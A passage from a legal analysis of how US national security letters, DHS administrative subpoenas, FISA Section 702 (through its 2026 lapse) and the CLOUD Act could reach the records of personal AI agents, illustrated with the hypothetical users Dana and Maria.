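Subsections (a) and (b) of section 2709 don't match. Subsection (a) requires communication companies to comply with requests for subscriber information, toll billing records (a phone company's list of calls) or "electronic communication transactional records". Subsection (b), which sets out what the FBI may request, lists only a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records. Congress added that list in 1993 and left out transactional records.

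The FBI asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the list of information it could request was complete or only gave examples. It hoped to get other identifying details, such as a subscriber's date of birth. *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008) concluded that the list was complete. Until the FBI sends a letter, a provider may not confirm that a particular person is its customer.

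According to a footnote in the opinion, the reference to transactional records in subsection (a) extends letters to services other than the telephone, but only for information "parallel to" subscriber details and toll billing records. Technology companies responded to the opinion by refusing requests for transactional records, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (2016). The FBI's lawyers relied on the footnote to argue that records of electronic messages parallel a phone bill. ODNI still lists transactional records among the information the FBI uses letters to get.

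The companies have the better reading of the text, because the phrase is missing from a list that the Justice Department itself calls complete. But the footnote gives the FBI some support. If a phone company must hand over a list of calls, it is hard to see why an email company could withhold a list of senders and recipients.

In June 2016, after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Senate Republicans tried to expand the list of records the FBI could get with a national security letter. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2016), would have added login history, IP addresses, routing information, session times and payment sources. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the FBI could use it to get web browsing history without a warrant, as the Congressional Record shows. The amendment received 58 votes to 38, two short of the 60 it needed, as Lardner reported in *Senate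 blocks access to online data without warrant*. The vote is weak evidence of what the law already meant, because the sponsors presented the amendment as a clarification, but it left the FBI without the clear authority it wanted.

When companies refused, the FBI went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for orders to produce business records. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of Section 215 Orders* (2016) found that the court approved 561 of these orders from 2012 to 2014, and that the median order took 115 days from request to approval. Some FBI agents switched to grand jury subpoenas because they were faster and involved less oversight.

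Business-records orders, the slower route, are also mostly unavailable now. According to ODNI, for most investigations begun since March 15, 2020, the government can get them only for airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. So the FBI might get Dana's ticket from the airline if it had specific facts suggesting that she was working for a foreign power, but it couldn't use such an order to get records from her agent's provider. For those, it would need a court order or warrant in a criminal case, or a provider willing to accept its reading of § 2709.

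### What a letter could get from Dana's agent account

The provider might object that § 2709 doesn't apply to it. The section covers providers of "wire or electronic communication service" and doesn't mention remote computing services, the category AI companies fit most easily. But a provider whose agent emails Maria for Dana looks more like a communication service. A company that denied being one to resist a letter would also weaken its users' legal protection, because the Stored Communications Act gives its firmest warrant protection to recent messages held by a communication service.

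If the section does apply, the provider must give the FBI Dana's name, address and length of service. The section's list does not include her conversations, memory entries, screenshots, copied mail or payment card details, and whether it includes her IP addresses and session times is disputed. A prosecutor could get the card details, IP addresses and session times with an ordinary subpoena, even from a county grand jury, so the undisputed reach of a national security letter is narrower.

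The hardest case is a list of the services Dana's agent contacted. Suppose that the provider removes every search term, file name and web address, leaving only this:

| Time | Service |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2:02 p.m. | Mail |
| Monday, 2:03 p.m. | Calendar |
| Monday, 2:05 p.m. | Airline |
| Wednesday, 9:40 p.m. | Bank |
| Thursday, 8:15 p.m. | Document editor |
| Thursday, 8:31 p.m. | Mail |
| Thursday, 8:32 p.m. | File storage |
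| Thursday, 8:50 p.m. | Ohio business registry |
| Thursday, 8:58 p.m. | Health insurance marketplace |

An FBI analyst could guess from the last two lines that Dana means to leave her job and work for herself. The analyst might also notice that the agent went from her mail to her file storage within a minute on Thursday, a pattern consistent with copying a document. Together with the bank visit and a sudden trip abroad, this could make her look like someone selling information.

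The FBI's guess about Dana's job would be right, but it would be wrong to suspect her. She asked for a freelance plan, and the agent chose to open the registry and copy the attachment. The FBI could not use the letter to get the conversation that would clear her. It would need a warrant for that, and the misleading list might help it get one.

The FBI could compare this list to a phone bill, which also shows who was contacted and when. The 2008 opinion supports the comparison because it counts a call record as a billing record whether or not the company charged for the call, so it would not matter whether the provider bills by the task. But a phone bill records contact with other people, so it has no equivalent for a line showing that Dana's agent opened her own calendar or files. The FBI's claim is strongest for a line showing that the agent emailed Maria, weak for file storage, and in between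 for the airline and the registry.

### The gag order and how a company can challenge it

The FBI can forbid the provider to tell anyone about the letter if an official of the same rank certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The provider may then tell only its lawyer, the people it needs to carry out the request, and anyone else the FBI allows. Section 2709 sets no end date for the ban.

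In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress made these gag orders easier to challenge and let companies publish limited information about how many letters they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that Congress did not adopt the idea of requiring a judge's approval before the FBI sends a letter.

A company can challenge the gag order in a national security letter under 18 U.S.C. § 3511, either by filing its own petition or simply by notifying the government that it wants a review. Once notified, the government has 30 days to ask a federal court for a nondisclosure order, and it must support the request with specific facts. The gag stays in place while the court decides. These challenges are hard to win because the judge must grant the order on finding "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the harms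 the FBI certified, and can read classified evidence that the company never sees.

The company can also ask a court to cancel or narrow the letter itself if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask a court to compel it, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys the court. A provider that thinks the list of Dana's services falls outside § 2709 can therefore hand over her name and address, withhold the list and leave the FBI to decide whether to sue. Dana can't do any of this because she doesn't know about the letter.

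### Homeland Security's demands for the names of critics

Administrative subpoenas seldom come with as much secrecy as national security letters, and the public knows more about how agencies have used them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can demand records in customs and immigration investigations. One of the laws that allow this, 19 U.S.C. § 1509, concerns records about imported goods. In recent years DHS has used such powers to ask technology companies to identify the people behind particular accounts.

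DHS could subpoena the same basic details from Dana's agent account as a prosecutor could, including her IP addresses and payment card. The FBI cannot clearly get all of this with a national security letter.

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that DHS had sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas in a few months to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Homeland Security has reportedly sent out hundreds of subpoenas*, DHS wanted names, email addresses and phone numbers for accounts that had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or posted where its officers were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the demands, according to a post that the International Business Times UK reproduced. EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) counts nearly 500 earlier subpoenas that ICE sent to Meta, Google and Twitter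 from 2018 to 2020.

EFF's list has 15 entries from 2025 and 2026, seven of them under the customs law. In ten, DHS withdrew at least one subpoena, usually after the user went to court or the company objected. One withdrawn subpoena targeted a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a federal prosecutor. In three entries, a company handed over data. Google gave ICE information about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, and T-Mobile disclosed data about the Minnesota journalist Georgia Fort and others on the date of the subpoena.

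As EFF points out, the public usually learns of a subpoena only when somebody fights it, so 10 withdrawals out of 15 can't be treated as an overall success rate. Companies may have quietly complied with most of the subpoenas that never became public. Only Reddit publishes a separate count of demands from DHS, and it reported 21 in the second half of 2025. A withdrawal also leaves the legal question open, because the judge no longer has a subpoena to rule on. In two cases, a grand jury subpoena replaced the one from DHS. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes a user in another case who complained of having no assurance that other demands weren't outstanding.

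Officials told the Times that they were investigating threats to ICE officers and interference with their work, and DHS has argued that identifying people who post officers' movements in real time could protect the officers. That is a serious reason to investigate a threat or a post that helps someone ambush an officer, but it doesn't explain why DHS should use a customs law, and it applies poorly to a pensioner's email or a student at a protest. In a letter to technology companies, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) accused DHS of going "far beyond" the narrow purposes of its subpoena powers. EFF considers the subpoenas unlawful and has urged companies to resist them in its *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026).

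No entry on EFF's list concerns a chatbot or an agent, but agents could easily bring their providers into such cases. Suppose Dana asks her agent to post a photo of an ICE raid to Reddit under a made-up name. The agent's browser runs on the provider's computers, so Reddit's records may show the provider's IP address instead of Dana's. DHS would then have a reason to subpoena the provider to find out which customer was using that address when the photo was posted.

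### Whether Chatrie weakens these tools

The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* that getting a phone's location history from a company is a search, even though the Stored Communications Act treats cell-site records as non-content. A record's classification as non-content therefore doesn't decide whether the Constitution protects it. If a court held that getting a list of an agent's tool calls was a search, the government would normally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, rather than a national security letter or administrative subpoena.

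The case for protecting Dana's list is fairly good because a stranger could use the list to reconstruct her week, and her agent added most of the lines without asking her. Justice Kagan's point that one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist applies equally to one connection to a clinic's booking site. The government would cite *Smith v. Maryland*, which still allows it to collect dialed numbers without a warrant, and could add that some courts have relaxed the warrant requirement for foreign intelligence.

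*Chatrie* may have more effect on how courts read § 2709. When a statute has two plausible readings, courts tend to avoid the one that raises a serious constitutional doubt, and this tendency now favors the companies on transactional records. However, a court can rule on the question only if a provider refuses a letter and the FBI goes to court to enforce it.

The ruling offers much less protection to someone whose name DHS wants. Courts have generally found no constitutional privacy right in basic account details, and nothing in *Chatrie* clearly changes that. An anonymous critic has better arguments based on the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech, and on the limits of the customs and immigration laws.

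### Dana and Maria under both tools

| Question | National security letter | Homeland Security subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | The FBI, in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations | DHS, in customs and immigration investigations |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | A senior FBI official, who certifies that the records are relevant | A DHS official; a judge only if someone objects or the company refuses |
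| Which agent records does it reach? | Name, address and length of service; telemetry is in dispute | Name, address, payment details, IP addresses and session times |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Dana's account, and Maria's if a US provider controls it | The same |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | Usually nobody may tell her; only the company can object | The company may tell her unless a judge forbids it; both can object |

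Maria has less protection than Dana from a national security letter. The rule against investigations based solely on protected speech covers only US persons, so the FBI could in principle investigate her because of something she wrote in a French newspaper. If an Irish subsidiary runs her account, the FBI may have trouble getting her records with a letter to the American parent. But if the provider accepts the FBI's view of transactional records, Maria's email address could appear in Dana's file each time Dana's agent writes to her.

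## FISA Section 702 before and after its repeal in June 2026

US intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order naming each target. This power is stronger than a national security letter, which may get the FBI little more than the name behind an account. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but orders already in force allow the program to continue until about March 17, 2027.

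No public record shows how the government applies Section 702 to personal AI agents. Any account of what it could collect from one is an inference from the statute and from official descriptions of how the program handles email and phone calls.

### How the program works

ODNI's annual report describes the process, which runs in six steps:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a group of 11 federal judges who work mostly in secret, to approve a certification. It lists the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and comes with rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The judges review the rules and the agencies' record of following them, but they don't approve individual targets.

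2. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI chooses a target, who must be a non-US person reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The analyst must also expect the target to have, receive or send foreign intelligence, and must write down the facts behind that expectation. Nobody has to suspect the target of doing anything wrong.

3. The analyst picks a selector, an identifier the target uses, such as an email address or phone number.

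4. The government sends a company a directive, an order to help with the collection, and the company supplies what it has for the selector.

5. The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center store the raw data in their own systems. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to one of its full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025.

6. Staff at each agency search their own store. They need a specific factual basis for expecting a search to turn up foreign intelligence, but the search term can be an American's name, phone number or email address.

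The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes refuses government requests. In February 2025 it turned down a new certification on drug trafficking. It approved a revised version in April, after the NSA and CIA had added a stricter test for information about Americans to their rules. According to the court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the government filed its main request for that year on January 17, and the court approved it two months later.

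A Section 702 target must be a foreigner abroad, but the agencies also collect the target's emails with people in the United States. They call this incidental collection, and three federal appeals courts have held that it needs no warrant, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

### What is still in force

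The expiry repealed all of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702. A transition rule keeps any order, authorization or directive issued before the repeal in effect until its own end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved the current one-year certification in March 2026. Its last day is March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

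A company that already has a directive can't simply stop complying. It can challenge the directive in the surveillance court, but the government can ask that court to enforce it and to punish a refusal as contempt. The company keeps its legal protection against lawsuits from customers. In a similar case in 2008, the court ruled that a company had to comply with a directive issued under an earlier law, even though that law had since expired.

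The law is less clear for a company that had no directive on June 12, which may be true of some AI companies. The transition rule preserves directives already issued. The government could argue that it also preserves the March authorization, and with it the power to issue new directives. A company could answer that a directive issued after the repeal has no statutory basis. Neither side would clearly win, and any dispute would probably take place in secret.

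By the same reasoning, the agencies can probably still add selectors to directives in force. If so, Maria could become a target as late as March 2027.

After that, the government would generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target. The attorney general must approve the application, which must include a sworn statement of facts. A judge of the surveillance court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one and uses the account in question. A narrow exception lets the attorney general approve surveillance without a court order, but it mainly covers lines that only foreign powers use, such as an embassy's private link, and wouldn't fit a commercial AI agent.

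Ordinary orders could not replace the program at its present size, since they covered 606 targets in 2025 and Section 702 covered almost 350,000. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. Such an order would work poorly for getting AI agents' records, because a company that gave up its customers' messages without being legally required to could face lawsuits under the Stored Communications Act.

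The repeal also ended Title VII's requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting a US person overseas. If Dana spends the weekend in Lyon, agencies should still need an ordinary FISA order to take her records from an American provider. But if they carry out the surveillance entirely overseas, her main remaining protection seems to be an older executive order that requires the attorney general's approval.

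### Whether an agent's provider can receive a directive

The government can send directives to an "electronic communication service provider". FISA's definition of that term has long covered more than phone and email companies. It includes telephone carriers, both types of company that the Stored Communications Act covers, and any other communication service provider with access to messages. An AI company that stores and processes customers' data is at least a remote computing service, one of the two Stored Communications Act types, on the reading that Pfefferkorn, Pell and Salgado defend. If they are right, it fell within FISA's definition before Congress changed it. The company then could not object to a directive, as it might to a national security letter, that the law doesn't cover companies of its kind.

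In 2024 Congress added to the providers covered by Section 702 "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or may do so. The full text, published by ODNI, exempts only places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. A company that runs Maria's agent easily fits the added wording because it has access to the servers that hold copies of her mail. If a small company rents its model from a larger one, both would probably fit.

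The government says it applies the wider definition narrowly, as it promised Congress. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attribute this claim to the government, and the details are classified. The promise would also matter little to an AI company that the older wording already covers.

S. 3893 would narrow the definition of "electronic communication service provider" and require a warrant for searches that use Americans' names or identifiers. If the bill removed only the 2024 addition to the definition, it would help landlords and repair firms but not users of AI agents. To take agents out of the program, Congress would have to narrow the older categories, which would also exclude ordinary cloud storage.

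### Maria as a target

Suppose Maria takes a job as an interpreter for the French foreign ministry. An NSA analyst expects her to hear about trade talks with the United States and targets her under the certification for foreign governments. The selector is her email address, which she also uses to log in to her AI agent.

A user's account may be held by the provider's Irish subsidiary. If the American parent company can reach the servers, the 2024 wording suggests that it must comply, because the duty depends on access to equipment. Whether an American company must hand over data it keeps in Europe is a wider question that has worried European governments for years.

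Public evidence on what companies hand over comes mostly from older services. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net, 2026), Apple's transparency report lists photos, email and device backups among the content a FISA order can reach, along with subscriber details and connection records. The list includes stored files as well as messages in transit, which suggests that a FISA order can also reach an agent's stored files.

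| Record in Maria's account | Could the government get it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Very likely | Whether talking to software is communication |
| Copies of mail and files | Almost certainly | Little |
| Action log and screenshots | Probably | Some steps have no human sender or recipient |
| Memory | Probably | The model wrote it and nobody sent it |
| Reasoning trace | Possibly | It may be the company's own record |
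| Telemetry | Almost certainly | Little |
| Saved logins | Unclear | They are keys to an account, not messages |

Every entry in the middle column is an inference. The entries are more favorable to the government than they would be under the Stored Communications Act, because the agencies don't have to fit each record into a category that determines how much proof they need. The same approval covers all the records, as long as the agencies are acquiring foreign intelligence through a target the rules allow.

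A directive for Maria's agent records, like a warrant, would not entitle the NSA to use a saved login to access her French bank account. But if her agent had already read the account to plan a budget, the agency might not need to, because the transactions would be in the action log and the screenshots.

An agent is also a more useful target than a mailbox. Maria might never email anyone about the trade talks, since her employer forbids it. But she might ask her agent to build a glossary of customs terms for Tuesday's meeting, and the agent might save a note that she is preparing for talks on steel. Agencies can keep collecting as long as the selector stays in use, so they would see each new note as well as what the account held when collection began.

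### How Dana's data gets in

Dana writes most weeks to Maria, a foreign target, so her letters would be in the collection even if neither woman had an agent. Maria's agent adds to what is collected about Dana. When it reads Dana's note about the train, it may save that she is visiting from Ohio, is between jobs and will be in Lyon until Monday. It may also copy all her earlier letters into an index. Maria's account then contains files about Dana, though Dana never opened an account there.

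Information about Maria in Dana's account is better protected. Dana's agent has saved that Maria has clinic appointments on Thursdays, but the government cannot target Dana under Section 702. Until 2017 the NSA also collected some messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one, which was known as "abouts" collection. Congress has since banned it. Asking the provider for every account whose memory mentions Maria would closely resemble the banned practice and would amount to a reverse search. So the government should be able to get the note that Dana's agent sent to Maria, but not Dana's conversation with her agent about Maria.

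A shared mailbox makes this much harder to apply. Suppose the two friends use one mailbox to plan a school reunion in Ohio. The mailbox contains messages between Dana and a caterer in Columbus, which Maria has never opened. A directive for Maria's personal email address would not collect them, because she neither sent nor received them. But her agent has indexed the whole mailbox, so the messages are now in its files.

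Section 702 forbids the government to intentionally acquire a communication, such as Dana's exchange with the caterer, when it knows that the sender and every recipient are in the United States. The government could argue that it is acquiring a transfer of data between Maria's agent and the mailbox on behalf of a user in France, and that a company sending a whole account doesn't know where each correspondent was. Dana would answer that copying a message doesn't change who sent it or who received it. That is the better reading of the ban, because otherwise any foreigner's agent could turn domestic mail into foreign intelligence by reading it. In practice, the ban might be enforced only after an analyst noticed that the exchange was domestic.

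Long threads cause a milder version of the same problem. If Dana's sister replies to a group message about the reunion, her words reach Maria and the agencies collect them lawfully. The agent may also save what it learned about the sister. Maria's file can therefore include anyone her agent has read about, as well as the people she writes to.

### Searching for Dana

Once Dana's letters are in a government database, an agency can search for them without going back to the provider. Suppose the FBI is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service wants her employer's client list. If Maria is also relevant to a full FBI investigation, the bureau will have Maria's data and can search it for Dana's email address.

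Since 2024, FBI agents have had to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching Section 702 data for a U.S. person's information. The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days, but no judge is involved. A local detective has no access to the database, and the FBI can't search it on the detective's behalf solely for evidence of an ordinary crime, except to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence or to respond to a threat to someone's life or safety.

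If the NSA used the letters in a report, it would normally replace Dana's name with a phrase such as "a US person". Officials who received the report could ask for the name but would have to show why they needed it.

The official figures, from ODNI, are:

| Year | Section 702 targets | FBI searches for Americans | NSA, CIA and counterterrorism center search terms for Americans | Ordinary FISA targets |
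|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 759 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 602 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 606 |

The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, lists 119,383 FBI searches for 2022, so the number of searches fell by 94% over the next three years. But the number of targets rose by 20% in 2025.

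None of these columns gives an exact count of people. The FBI counts each search term once a year, however often its staff use it, and one American may have ten terms. If one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. Nobody can work out from the table how many Americans have messages in the databases.

The FBI's total may also leave out some searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filter tools that let analysts pull Americans' messages from the data without the required approvals, written reasons or records, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. If the tools left no record of a search, an official count would miss it. The court ordered agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the search rules, according to administration talking points obtained by the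 New York Times and cited by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion is still secret, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

### The argument over a warrant

The government defends Section 702 mainly by pointing to its results. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff found that Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, up from 59% the year before. The staff also reported that agencies had used the program to capture terrorists, stop cyberattacks and intercept drugs, and had followed its targeting rules in more than 99.8% of cases. These are the staff's findings alone because the board had no quorum to vote on the report, but the staff had access to classified material that outside critics lack.

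The share of briefings that use Section 702 data is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, and most critics don't dispute it. They want a judge to approve searches for Americans, which is a separate step. The share is weak evidence about that step, because a briefing on Chinese hackers may rely entirely on messages between people in China.

The government argues that it already holds the data lawfully and that searching it collects nothing new. It says it needs to search quickly, often before it has enough evidence for a warrant, to find out whether an American is a spy's contact or a hacker's victim. The board's staff say that searches for Americans have helped avert threats to lives and infrastructure, though their public examples are general. According to ODNI, 3,934 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 concerned people it was investigating, and 786 were mainly meant to protect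 the person searched for.

The staff also worry that the FBI now searches too little. Some of the drop in searches since 2022 reflects paperwork, fatigue with audits and agents' fear that a mistake will hurt their careers. A warrant rule would discourage searches further. The surveillance court issued 278 ordinary orders in 2025, so if each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms required one, either the court would have to change greatly or the FBI would have to search far less.

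Critics answer that the program avoids the need for warrants by targeting foreigners, and that searching the results for an American gets around the Fourth Amendment. The FBI would need a warrant or an ordinary FISA order to take Dana's letters from her provider, but it needs only a supervisor's or attorney's approval to read the same letters in Maria's file. The record also supports some distrust. The surveillance court in 2021 and the board in 2023 both described serious failures in how the FBI searched the data. The board's staff think the 2024 reforms have largely worked, and report that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans from April to November 2024 complied with the rules. But that figure covers only the first months after the reforms, and it came out two weeks after the court's secret ruling on the filters.

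Courts have begun to treat searches of communications already collected under Section 702 as a separate constitutional question. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists, challenged the use of Section 702 in his case. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the incidental collection of his emails but sent the case back for more facts on whether agents had searched the collected data for him. In December 2024 a trial judge ruled that such searches had required a warrant, but she allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses the case.

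Critics can also argue by analogy to *Chatrie* that an FBI agent who may look up any American in collected messages has much the same power as police who may pick any two hours from a complete location record. The difference is that the government in *Chatrie* was taking records from a company, while the FBI agent is searching messages the government has already collected.

Agents strengthen the critics' case. An email from Dana to Maria contains what Dana chose to say, but the memory of Maria's agent may contain conclusions about Dana that Dana never wrote and that may be wrong. A search for Dana's name would find the conclusion first because it is short. A sensible compromise might let analysts check whether a match exists but require a judge's approval before they read it, with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

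*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers from the proposals that a warrant rule of this kind would protect only US persons, so agencies could still search for foreigners like Maria without a warrant.

### The attempt to bring it back

Congress had already postponed the deadline twice in 2026. The second extension, at the end of April, was for 45 days. Senator Wyden, the leading advocate of a warrant rule, accepted it after the two heads of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for publication of the court's March opinion (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). The administration didn't publish the opinion. In a June 3 letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights.

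A week later Wyden offered to renew the program for nine months with a warrant requirement, or for five weeks with transparency reforms. Senator John Cornyn objected to both, according to Demand Progress' *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026), and Section 702 expired that Friday. Supporters had less to lose than usual from missing the deadline because the March certification was already in place.

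The main plan for renewing Section 702 is now to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, in July, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), and by November the two chambers were negotiating a joint text. Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that the aim was to add Section 702 to that text. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Section 702 renewed before the new Congress arrives in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that he expects the new Congress to insist on "a very different 702".

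The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November that delay would endanger lives. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups, including EFF, asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. EFF's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that a power of this size deserves its own debate. That is a fair point, since members who want a warrant rule may be unable to vote against the surveillance without also voting against soldiers' pay.

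The opinion at the center of the dispute remains secret. Under a 2024 law, the government should have finished reviewing it for release by September 13. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain it on November 24. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702, and the latest public reports did not show that negotiators had decided whether to include it in the defense bill. The program ends on March 17, 2027 if Congress does nothing. If negotiators add Section 702 to the bill without changes, the agencies can ask the court for a new certification before then.

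### Dana and Maria under FISA

| Question | Dana, in Ohio | Maria, in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | The FBI, through an ordinary FISA order; nobody may target her under Section 702 | The NSA or FBI under Section 702 until about March 17, 2027; after that, through an ordinary FISA order |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | A surveillance court judge, on probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power | An analyst, under rules the court approves once a year; no judge approves her as a target |
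| Which agent records does it reach? | With an order, probably all of them | Probably nearly all of them |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Her account, plus whatever about her is in Maria's | Her account, if a US company can reach it, with Dana's letters in it |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | Only if the government plans to use the material against her | Nobody has to tell her; the provider can object |

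The government gave notice that it planned to use FISA material in two criminal proceedings in 2024 and six in 2025. Dana could challenge the surveillance only if her case were one of them.

Maria can complain without knowing whether she was ever a target. A 2022 executive order created a review process for people in approved countries, and the United States approved the EU's members. Maria would first complain to the French data protection authority, and a special US court could eventually review the result. The court can order the agencies to delete data they collected unlawfully. But the reply to Maria would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had read her agent's records.

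## The CLOUD Act and demands across borders

Section 702 can reach Maria because she lives abroad, but her living abroad used to be an obstacle for an American prosecutor with an ordinary warrant. US courts disagreed on whether a warrant could make an American company hand over records it kept in another country. In 2018, Congress settled that it could by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The Act also lets some foreign governments send their own orders directly to American companies.

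### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York signed a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details, which it kept in the United States, but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The company stored mail near the country where a user claimed to live, without checking the claim.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard both arguments in *Microsoft v. U.S.* (2016), a dispute over email stored in Dublin. Microsoft stressed that Congress had used the word "warrant" in the Stored Communications Act, and that warrants have traditionally let officers seize things on US territory but generally not abroad. The government replied that its officers weren't seizing anything in Dublin, because the email company collects the records itself and delivers them.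 It compared this to a subpoena, which requires a company to produce records it controls wherever it keeps them. Each side was partly right, since this kind of warrant requires probable cause, as a search does, but the company collects the records.

The court sided with Microsoft, reasoning that the Act protects privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin. The government could still ask Ireland for the emails under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which each country promises to collect evidence for the other, but such requests are slow. The ruling also meant that a suspect in New York could put his emails beyond the reach of a US warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. It was even harder to apply to Google, whose systems automatically moved pieces of files between countries. Several judges elsewhere declined to follow the ruling.

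The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, the government got a new warrant, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

### Records in a company's control

The first half of the Act, now section 2713 of Title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider to preserve or disclose customer content and records within the provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

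Jennifer Daskal, a former White House security official, points out in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026) that the Act changed neither the standard nor the process for a demand, though critics often describe it as a new surveillance power. An American detective needs the same warrant for Maria's conversations whether they are stored in Virginia or Frankfurt. The Act creates no new ground for a demand, and it doesn't give US courts authority over a foreign company that was previously beyond their reach.

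Daskal is right about the text, but Maria still lost a protection. After the Microsoft ruling, a New York warrant could not reach data on a server in Dublin, and now it can. The sentence also applies to the weaker tools in the same chapter of the US Code, such as subpoenas, national security letters and preservation requests, so a detective could use a preservation request to make the provider preserve Maria's memory entries in Frankfurt.

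*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, explains that control of records has replaced their location as the deciding factor. The phrase "possession, custody, or control" comes from the rules for civil lawsuits, and courts apply it in two ways. Some ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the records, and others ask whether it has the practical ability. An American company that wholly owns an Irish subsidiary will usually meet both tests, unless it has built the subsidiary's systems so that the parent's staff can't access them.

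Unlike email, agents raise the question of whether a provider controls data that it can reach but does not store. Suppose Maria's mailbox is with a French company and her agent stays signed in to it. The agent's provider possesses the mail that the agent has indexed. The rest is on the French company's server, but the provider's computer holds the cookie that would open it. Under the practical test, a prosecutor could argue that the provider controls the whole mailbox. Under the legal test that argument fails, because Maria gave access so that the agent could work for her, and the provider has no right to use it for anyone else. The legal test gives the better answer, because under the practical test a warrant to one provider would open every account its customer had connected.

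### Asking a court to set the order aside

A provider that would break foreign law by complying can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. The CLOUD Act (2018) has a special procedure for this, but few cases qualify. The demand must be for content, and the provider must file within 14 days. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and lives outside the United States, and that disclosure risks violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". This is a government that has an executive agreement with the United States and gives companies similar rights to object.

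The judge can set the demand aside only if disclosure would violate that law and the interests of justice favor the provider. In deciding what justice favors, the judge weighs, among other things, both governments' interests, the penalties the company faces, the customer's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in time some other way. Until the judge decides, the provider must preserve the records but usually doesn't have to produce them.

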